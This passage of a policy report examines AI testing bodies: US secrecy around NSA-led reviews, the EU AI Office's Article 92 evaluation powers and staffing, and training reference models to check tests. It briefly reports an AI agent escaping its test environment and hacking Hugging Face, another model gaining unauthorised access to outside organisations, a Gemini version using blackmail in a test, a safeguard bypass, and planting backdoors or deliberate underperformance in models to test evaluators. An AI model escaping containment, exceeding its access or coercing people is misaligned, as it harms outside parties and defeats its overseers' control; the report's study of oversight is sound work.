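Some people quoted in the story see an advantage, because closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. AISI offers some support for this view. It is part of a government department, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Yet AISI publishes tests of American models and wrote openly about its own accident in July. So a tester can be close to the head of government and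 still publish, provided the government wants it to. A later British government could change its mind, and AISI could do little to stop it.

### The case for secrecy

The administration says it wants to protect government systems and critical infrastructure (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA has far more experience with real cyberattacks than CAISI, and could build tests around software flaws that nobody outside government knows about. Publishing those tests would reveal the flaws. Developers may also share an unreleased model more readily if they know the results will stay secret.

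These are good reasons to classify the test questions and some of the results. Budd accepts that the NSA should have a large role, but he wants it to work with CAISI and wants CAISI to publish whatever it can. He points out that the centre's reports on DeepSeek warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. Those businesses could not have acted on the warnings if the reports had been kept from them.

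The security argument is weaker for the framework itself. A government can explain who must be consulted, how long a review takes and how a company becomes a trusted partner without revealing how to attack anything. The argument is also weak for tests of open-weight models, because a hostile state can run its own tests on the same weights. Even for closed models, a government can compromise, as AISI does by publishing scores on its hacking tests but keeping most of the puzzles private.

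### The critics and their proposals

Keeping the framework secret may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the big developers have read the framework, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it has to plan without knowing the rules. A coalition from the left and right has called on the White House to publish the rules.

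Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, makes a broader complaint about accountability but concedes that few people would object to the order's security measures on their own. The Federation of American Scientists objects specifically that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. If the NSA set the threshold too high, for example, a dangerous model could avoid the early review and the public would never learn why.

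This is why the Federation wants federally funded research centres to check the standards before the agencies make their decision. The government already does something similar with FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a service before officials decide whether to authorise it. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

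The proposal would add time and cost to a review that can last at most 30 days. The delay should be small if the centres check the standards once and update them occasionally, but it could be serious if they have to check every model. The Federation thinks the cost is manageable.

Research centres of this kind would be good at finding technical errors. They would help less against political pressure, because the Defense Department sponsors them and the NSA is part of the same department. Their reports on classified tests would also stay secret. Congress could strengthen the check by requiring the centres to also send their findings to its intelligence committees, whose members can read classified material and don't work for the president.

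## The EU AI Office: legal power to test and the means to use it

AISI and CAISI test closed models only when developers agree. The EU AI Office can order developers to give it access and fine those that refuse. It has had these powers since August 2026 but does not appear to have used them yet.

### What Article 92 allows

The AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. It sets stricter rules for the most advanced ones, which pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as helping with large cyberattacks or escaping human control. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the Office, which is part of the Commission, two grounds for evaluating a model:

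- It may check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has already gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It may investigate the systemic risks of an advanced model, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

Either way, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, though it does not need the Board's approval. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing and safeguards. The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. The Commission can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

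The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out rules for applying Article 92. It lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, which Article 92 doesn't mention, as well as the source code and access to the machines that host the model. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also set a minimum speed for the service, so that the developer can't provide one too slow to test, and order the developer to stop logging the test. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

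AISI has to negotiate for most of these things. The regulation does not list a "helpful only" version of a model, but the Office could presumably demand one if the developer's staff have it. It is less clear whether "access to model weights" lets the Office take a copy away. A developer could argue that the Office may examine the weights only on the developer's premises, and a court might have to decide.

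CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, had called for "significant improvements" to the draft regulation.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million, and the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Fines take time because the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can then go to court. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings.

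### What the Office has done so far

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission still prefers to start with informal talks, and its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer additional questions.

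In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient. It is unclear whether Virkkunen was describing the requests of 24 August.

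If the answers to the formal requests are also insufficient, the Office will have its first ground for an evaluation. But legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, perhaps because they happened during tests and not while customers were using the models.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, it did not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92. Article 92 doesn't require an announcement, so an evaluation could be under way.

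Four months is not especially slow. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the Office's position with early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect for large platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

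### Staff and money

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who don't also have to enforce a law.

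The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 just for supervising general-purpose models. The Office now also supervises many AI products made by the same companies as the underlying models, and some of the 71 work on that.

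The Office was slow to fill important posts. Its safety unit had no head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. The Office also lacked a lead scientific adviser, whose job includes helping with model tests, but had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, by the time enforcement began.

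In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave the Office's budget as €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million AISI started with. The Office also promotes AI research and innovation, so only part of its budget can go to testing. At least two of its staff moved to AISI that year.

The Office has some practical experience of testing. In July 2025, it and two other members of the international network of testing bodies ran the agent tests in a joint cybersecurity exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

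### Contractors

The Office buys much of its testing work from outside. It offered six contracts worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. Each of these contractors helps the Office work out how the harm could happen and how much risk is too much, and most also write tests that the Commission keeps private. The sixth covers software and cloud support for testing agents, according to the tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*.

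The weapons contract lasts three years. If the others do too, the Office is spending about €3 million a year on all six, or half a million on each. IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI would spend about seven times as much on developing tests and standards. The Office's €3 million a year should pay for a reasonable set of tests, but probably not for replacing them each time models become too capable for them.

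FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the weapons contract. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists five other organisations in the group. One of them, SecureBio, had already won a contract to write biological tests for CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). If SecureBio misjudges which steps in making a weapon are hard for a beginner, the AI Office and CAISI could both make the same mistake.

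Experts with no ties to the industry are also hard to find. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the past 12 months, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. The scientific panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI. Members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests. A stricter rule would exclude many of the people who know how to run these tests.

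### The Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, helps the Office decide which models to examine and how. In February 2026, the Centre and the Office published a paper in *Science* on how to get useful evidence from tests without overburdening developers (Joint Research Centre, *New paper in Science*, 2026).

The centre has also published studies by outside experts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examine how to measure the computing that went into training a model. This matters because the Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. They describe two approaches, one based on the model and one on the hardware. Common versions of the two are:

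calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

calculations ≈ chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × training time

Suppose a developer reports training a model with 100 billion parameters, all used for every token, on 20 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The developer also reports using 10,000 chips for 35 days (about 3 million seconds). If each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second and ran at 40% of that speed, the second formula also gives about 1.2 × 10^25. If the chips had run for 100 days, the second result would be almost three times as high, and the Office could ask what the extra computing was for.

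Comparing the two results can catch a careless or clumsy report, but a developer that wanted to hide a training run could make the figures agree, because it supplies all of them. Erben and colleagues therefore also consider monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

### If the Office ordered a test

Suppose a developer reports that its new closed model gives an untrained person no real help in making a biological weapon. The Office suspects that the developer tested the model with too small a token budget. It asks for the transcripts, finds the developer's response inadequate, consults the Board and orders access to a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. The table shows what the Office would need from others at each step.

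| Step | From the developer | From contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Question the safety report | Documents and transcripts | Advice on how much risk is too much |
| Obtain the model | The right version, correctly set up | Nothing |
| Host it with the developer | Servers, and a promise not to log the test | Nothing |
| Or host it elsewhere | The weights and the software to run them | Servers and technical support |
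| Write the test | Nothing | Most of the questions and the marking scheme |
| Run the test | Help if the model malfunctions | Test software, and specialists for trials with people |
| Decide what to do | Its response to the findings | Explanations of the results |

The Office would probably start testing on the developer's servers, because that is quicker and avoids moving the weights. It could order the developer to stop logging, but to check compliance it would need access to the servers and someone who understood them.

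Hosting the model elsewhere need not cost much. Three servers at $24 an hour each would cost about $52,000 for 30 days. They could run a model as large as Kimi K3, though the size of a closed model is usually secret. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation addresses where the Office would get its own computing power. The Office could rent servers for a test this small, though Europe also has public supercomputers under its EuroHPC programme.

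The AI Office might be able to get compute through a €180 million cloud contract, reported by Verdict, that serves all EU institutions. One of the four suppliers works with Mistral, a French AI developer, and with a joint venture between Thales and Google Cloud. A rival of Google or Mistral would probably object to having its model weights on that supplier's servers, so the Office would do better to choose one of the other three. With any supplier, it would also have to protect the weights from foreign spies, which may be harder than running the model.

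The Office relies on contractors most for the test itself. FAR.AI's group would supply most of the questions, and the Office could also hire contractors for red-teaming or a trial of how much the model helps people. Its own staff would still have to judge whether the questions were good and whether a low score reflected the model or the way the test was set up. If they couldn't, the Office would be trusting a contractor instead of the developer. That would still be an improvement, because the contractor has less reason to want the model to pass.

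### Can legal power replace technical capacity?

The Office could oversee developers without running every test itself. It could order a developer to hand over its test records, appoint experts to repeat the doubtful parts, and fine the developer for false answers. Tax authorities work in much the same way, checking accounts that companies keep themselves. This approach puts most of the cost on companies that can easily afford it, and a small office can use it on several developers at once.

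The Office's legal powers work only if its staff can recognise a bad answer from a company. They have to notice when a token budget was too small or a scaffold stopped attempts early, which takes much the same expertise as running a test. For example, an order for access would not have prevented the configuration problem in the GPT-5.5 safeguards that OpenAI gave AISI. A recall or a large fine would also need evidence strong enough to hold up in court against a company with far more technical staff.

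The Office's legal power would not have helped against the US ban on foreign users in June 2026 either. Its strongest threat is to keep a model off the European market, and the ban had already done that.

The opposite view is that skilled testers without legal power depend on developers' goodwill. Anthropic's decision to launch Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI is good evidence for this. Before August, Europe also depended on goodwill. Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, but Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory once the Office's powers took effect.

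A testing body can earn some of a developer's goodwill by finding flaws the developer can fix. AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI learned what to fix. A regulator with no skilled testers can offer little help of this kind. But goodwill is least reliable when a developer is in a hurry or expects a bad result, which is also when a test matters most. Testing open-weight models requires neither goodwill nor legal power, so for those models testing capacity is clearly worth more than legal power.

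The EU now has too few people to make full use of its legal powers, so the 40 new posts should help it more than another law would. In the meantime, the AI Office could start with a modest case. If a developer's answers give it grounds, the Office could use the developer's own servers to rerun a few tests from the safety report with a larger token budget. A handful of people could do that in a few weeks, and the Office would learn whether its orders for access work in practice before it needs one urgently.

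## Models trained with public money as a basis for comparison

Testing bodies often get scores they can't fully explain. For example, GLM-5.2 did much better on a public software test than on CAISI's private one.

Chemists check their equipment by measuring something whose composition they already know. NIST sells jars of peanut butter with certified contents, and a food laboratory whose measurements don't match the certified values knows that its equipment or method is at fault. A testing body could check its AI tests in a similar way with a reference model, which is a model whose training data, training method and intermediate versions it knows in full.

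### What a known model could show

A testing body that suspects the questions in a public test have leaked into training data can remove them from a reference model's data before training. If this clean model scores 40% on both the public test and a similar private one, the two tests are about equally hard for it. A developer's model that scores 80% on the public test and 50% on the private one has probably seen some of the public questions. This isn't proof, since two tests can be equally hard for a weak model but not for a strong one. The testing body could also train a second copy of the reference model with the questions left in, to measure how many points a leak adds.

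Saved intermediate versions of a model let a tester follow how an ability grows. If a score stays at zero for most of training and then jumps, the ability may have appeared suddenly, or the test may have given no credit for partial progress. The tester can find out which by testing the saved versions on easier tasks. A government that wants early warning of a dangerous ability needs tests that measure partial progress.

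A testing body can also train copies of a model that differ in one deliberate way. It could plant a backdoor in one copy, train another to do badly on purpose, leave a third unchanged, and ask testers who don't know which is which to tell them apart. Their success rate would show how far to trust their methods on a closed model, where nobody outside the company knows the right answer.

Even a developer can learn from a model whose training recipe is known. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares Google's Gemini with Olmo, a fully open model, to find out why an early-stage version of Gemini got confused about dates and used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The main cause was the "teacher", an existing model whose answers Gemini had learned to imitate. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with those of a different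 teacher removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. Someone who could only talk to the finished Gemini could hardly have found this.

Finally, a series of reference models of different sizes would show how much capability a given amount of computing produces. If a developer reported using 10^24 calculations to train a model that scored far above the public series at that level, the developer might have better methods or data, or might have used more computing than it reported. The AI Office would have a reason to ask, since the AI Act's rules depend partly on the amount of computing used in training.

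### Apertus, Olmo and BritLLM

The Swiss model Apertus is the best example of a large, fully open model built with public money. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe it as the largest fully open model at its release in September 2025. "Fully open" means that outsiders get more than the weights, including the training code, the scripts that rebuild the training data, and intermediate versions of the model.

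Olmo comes from Ai2, a non-profit in Seattle founded by Paul Allen of Microsoft. It is just as open, but public money has played a smaller part in it so far. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation promised Ai2 $75 million, and Nvidia promised another $77 million, to build open models for scientists. Olmo 3 came out three months later, so the foundation's grant probably paid for little of it.

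| | Apertus | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| Parameters | 8 billion and 70 billion | 7 billion and 32 billion |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages | About 6 trillion tokens, mostly English |
| Hardware for the largest model | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200s | Up to 1,024 Nvidia H100s |
| Training calculations, largest model | 6.7 × 10^24 | About 10^24 |
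| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | No | Yes |

BritLLM, a project led by University College London, is much further from being a useful reference model. It concentrates on the languages of the UK, and its own models have only about 3 billion parameters. In September 2025 the project, by then called UK-LLM, announced a model for Welsh and English that it had developed on Isambard-AI with Nvidia and Bangor University. The model started from Nvidia's existing Nemotron models, which is a sensible way to get a good Welsh chatbot. But the British team did not control most of the training, so a testing body would have little control over the data the model was trained on.

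Apertus meets most of the requirements on paper. Hernández-Cano and colleagues even planted a set of "poison and canaries" in its training data. Canaries are distinctive pieces of text that let researchers check later whether the model memorised them.

But Apertus could make leaked test questions look less harmful than they are. Its developers used a training method called Goldfish, which doesn't train the model to predict some of the tokens in each passage. The model therefore can't easily recite a passage, even after seeing it 128 times, and a leaked question would probably raise its score by less than an ordinary model's.

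Apertus is also too weak for the tests that matter most to governments. It can hold 65,536 tokens at once, while AISI gives agents up to 50 million tokens per hacking puzzle, so a scaffold would have to keep discarding or summarising the model's earlier work. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list long reasoning and reinforcement learning on checkable problems as future work, and much of current agents' skill comes from both. If Apertus solved none of the puzzles, a tester would learn nothing about whether the puzzles worked. Olmo 3 has had this kind of training and its recipe is published, so it is the better choice for studying how agents and reasoning models get their abilities. But it is smaller than Apertus and would still be of little use on the hardest tests.

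### A safeguard tested on purpose-built models

AISI has shown how much a testing body can learn from models far smaller than Apertus. In October 2026 it published a study of data filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. Developers have sometimes cited this safeguard to justify releasing weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

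Some open biological models already come with filtered data, but a tester who downloads one can't tell how well it would have performed without the filter. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained both versions themselves. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The researchers used an existing design, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each size on the full data and on versions without some or all of the proteins found in viruses, using the same number of training steps for every model.

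One test was to predict how mutations change a protein, scored by the correlation between the model's ranking and laboratory results. The table shows how much the correlation improved from the smallest model to the largest.

| | Proteins from viruses | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Full training data | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| All viral proteins removed | +0.071 | +0.231 |

The filter removed almost two-thirds of the improvement on viral proteins but practically none of the improvement on other proteins.

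When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the missing data, however, almost all of the lost performance came back. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 GPU and cost $47–79. The original training took about 5.7 × 10^21 calculations by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), and undoing the filter took less than half a percent as many.

The cost of reversing the filtering rose with the size of the model, so filtering could be a more serious obstacle in much larger models, though an earlier study of chatbots is not very encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), some of them from AISI, trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtering withstood further training far better than safeguards added later, but Maiwald and colleagues calculate that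 anyone with suitable data could still reverse it for less than $100.

The protein study has some weaknesses. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes. One family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss on one test. Better predictions about viral proteins also don't necessarily mean a greater ability to cause harm, which nobody yet knows how to measure for this type of model.

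Still, AISI could not have got this result by testing finished models, and the work didn't need much computing. The researchers credit Isambard-AI for computing resources. Training one of the largest models there would have taken roughly 4,000–5,000 GPU-hours, half of what a first-time user can get.

### Who has proposed this for oversight

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed training a reference model specifically so that governments can check their tests. Supporters of public models usually want to help scientists, serve neglected languages or make a country less dependent on foreign companies. Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention audits, but they mean audits of Apertus itself by outsiders. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments monitor AI by measuring systems built by others.

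AISI has come closest to providing a reference model, through the filtering studies and its work on backdoors, but it trained those models for individual experiments. A reference model would stay in use for years, and several testing bodies could run it to see whether their results agree. The international network that met in Seoul in July 2026 would be well placed to organise this, but it has announced no plan to do so.

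### How long Isambard-AI would need

A testing body that wanted a model closer to the frontier would have to train a much larger one. The training time is the number of calculations divided by the speed the machine actually achieves.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, and each can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Large training runs often reach about 40% of the peak speed, which gives

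5,448 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 calculations a second.

At that rate, 10^25 calculations take 53 days, and 10^26 take 531 days, about a year and a half.

Apertus is a good check on this estimate because Switzerland trained it on the same type of chip. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think that a team with a working set-up could realistically train the 70-billion-parameter model in 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including interruptions. At that pace, the chips would average 21% of their peak speed, about half of what the estimate assumes.

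| Training run | Calculations | Isambard-AI at 40% of peak | Isambard-AI at Apertus's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | 36 days | 68 days |
| Larger model | 10^25 | 53 days | 100 days |
| Much larger model | 10^26 | 531 days | 1,004 days |

The Swiss team's problems partly explain the slower pace. A fault in the GPU driver made the speed unpredictable, an error in the operating system crashed whole servers, and the storage was too slow at first. With thousands of chips, something failed every few hours, so the team had to save the model's weights often to avoid losing much work. A British team could reuse the Swiss fixes, and training at lower precision would also save time. Even so, 40% looks optimistic for a first attempt on a public machine.

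A training run of 10^25 calculations would use 7–13 million GPU-hours. The government's open access call in 2026 offered about 8 million in total to all applicants, so training one such model could easily displace a whole round of research. At a little over £1 per GPU-hour, the run would cost around £8–15 million, and a run of 10^26 calculations would cost ten times as much. These figures exclude salaries, failed attempts and the smaller experiments a team needs to do before the final run.

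### What more chips would not buy

A year and a half is a long time, but it is surprisingly short if 10^26 calculations are enough for a frontier model, as they apparently can be. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

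So Isambard-AI could in principle do as many calculations as went into some of the leading Claude models. That would not mean Britain could train a model as good as Claude. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says his colleague Sam McCandlish believes that Anthropic also trains more efficiently than its rivals. If he is right, even another leading company might need more computation for the same result.

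Reinforcement learning seems to account for much of the difference. Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison is rough, because the two companies measure loss on different text and the ability scores come from tests with different settings. But it suggests that a public project could match a company's initial training and still end up with a much weaker model.

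The public project would have to work out the companies' methods itself. METR got unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A company that won't let METR describe its methods is unlikely to give them to a government for a fully open model.

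Small experiments can't easily replace those methods either. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help small models little or not at all but help large ones a great deal. In its invented example, dividing a model into experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 calculations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A team that tried the idea only on the small model might drop it. For the same reason, a testing body can't simply extend a curve from small reference models to predict what a frontier developer will get for its money.

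A public model may also have to be trained without some of the data that companies use. The Swiss team left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including older copies of those sites. A government has good reasons to respect such opt-outs, but if it does, it can't assume that its model was trained on the same material as a company's.

### Is one worth building?

Cost and staffing are strong objections to building a large reference model, but not to building small ones. A run of 10^25 calculations could cost up to a quarter of AISI's annual budget if AISI had to pay for the computing. Apertus needed a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors, while AISI has only a little over 100 technical staff, who would have to stop testing models to build a large reference model.

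A cheaper option is to start from an intermediate version of Apertus and redo only the last part of its training. Repeating the final 5% with different data would take all of Isambard-AI three or four days at Apertus's pace and cost about half a million pounds. This wouldn't work for testing a data filter, because the model would already have been trained on the dangerous material, but it could show how much a score rises when test questions leak into the training data at a late stage.

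Reference models also go out of date quickly, because a model stops being useful for a test once the tasks have become too hard for it. A series of models that shows how performance improves with more compute goes out of date even faster, because algorithms keep improving. A government would have to train a new large model every year or so to keep up. An older model may stay useful for much longer for studying training itself, such as whether a filter works.

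The danger from leaked weights depends on the model. An ordinary public model trained with 10^25 calculations would probably be weaker than GLM-5.2, which criminals can already download, so a leak would do little extra harm. Leaking a version deliberately trained to be dangerous, or a specialised biological model, could do more harm. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights, the data they had filtered and the code for undoing the filter. That seems right, but other testing bodies have to repeat the training to check the result. Dangerous models like these would need restricted access, which removes part of the benefit of an open reference model.

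An overseer that builds the model also has a conflict of interest. Its staff might choose tests on which their own model does well, or be slow to admit that it is unsafe. The problem would be worst for the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act and also funds open European language models. AISI has less of a conflict because it doesn't regulate anyone. The simplest solution is for universities to build the models and testing bodies to use them, as Google DeepMind's researchers used Olmo.

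The best argument against a large reference model is that GLM-5.2 and other leading open-weight models already serve part of its purpose for free. They are only months behind the frontier, and their weights never change. A testing body can therefore rerun GLM-5.2 whenever it updates a test and attribute any change in the score to the test. CAISI's common scale already uses results from older models to link its tests. No public project is likely to produce a reference model nearly as capable.

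Outsiders can't tell exactly how leading open-weight models were trained. Z.ai, for example, has not published GLM-5.2's training data, so nobody else can rule out that test questions leaked into it or train a copy that differs in one known way. A testing body therefore has good reason to use both leading open-weight models, to check that a difficult test still works, and small models with known training, to find out what causes a result.

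A testing body could do this without a national frontier model. It could train small models for particular questions, as AISI does, and ask the developers of Apertus or Olmo to include material useful for testing in their next training run. For example, it could supply two sets of equally difficult questions and ask the developers to train on only one. The Apertus team has already put canaries in its training data, and a few thousand extra questions would add almost nothing to the cost of training on 15 trillion tokens.
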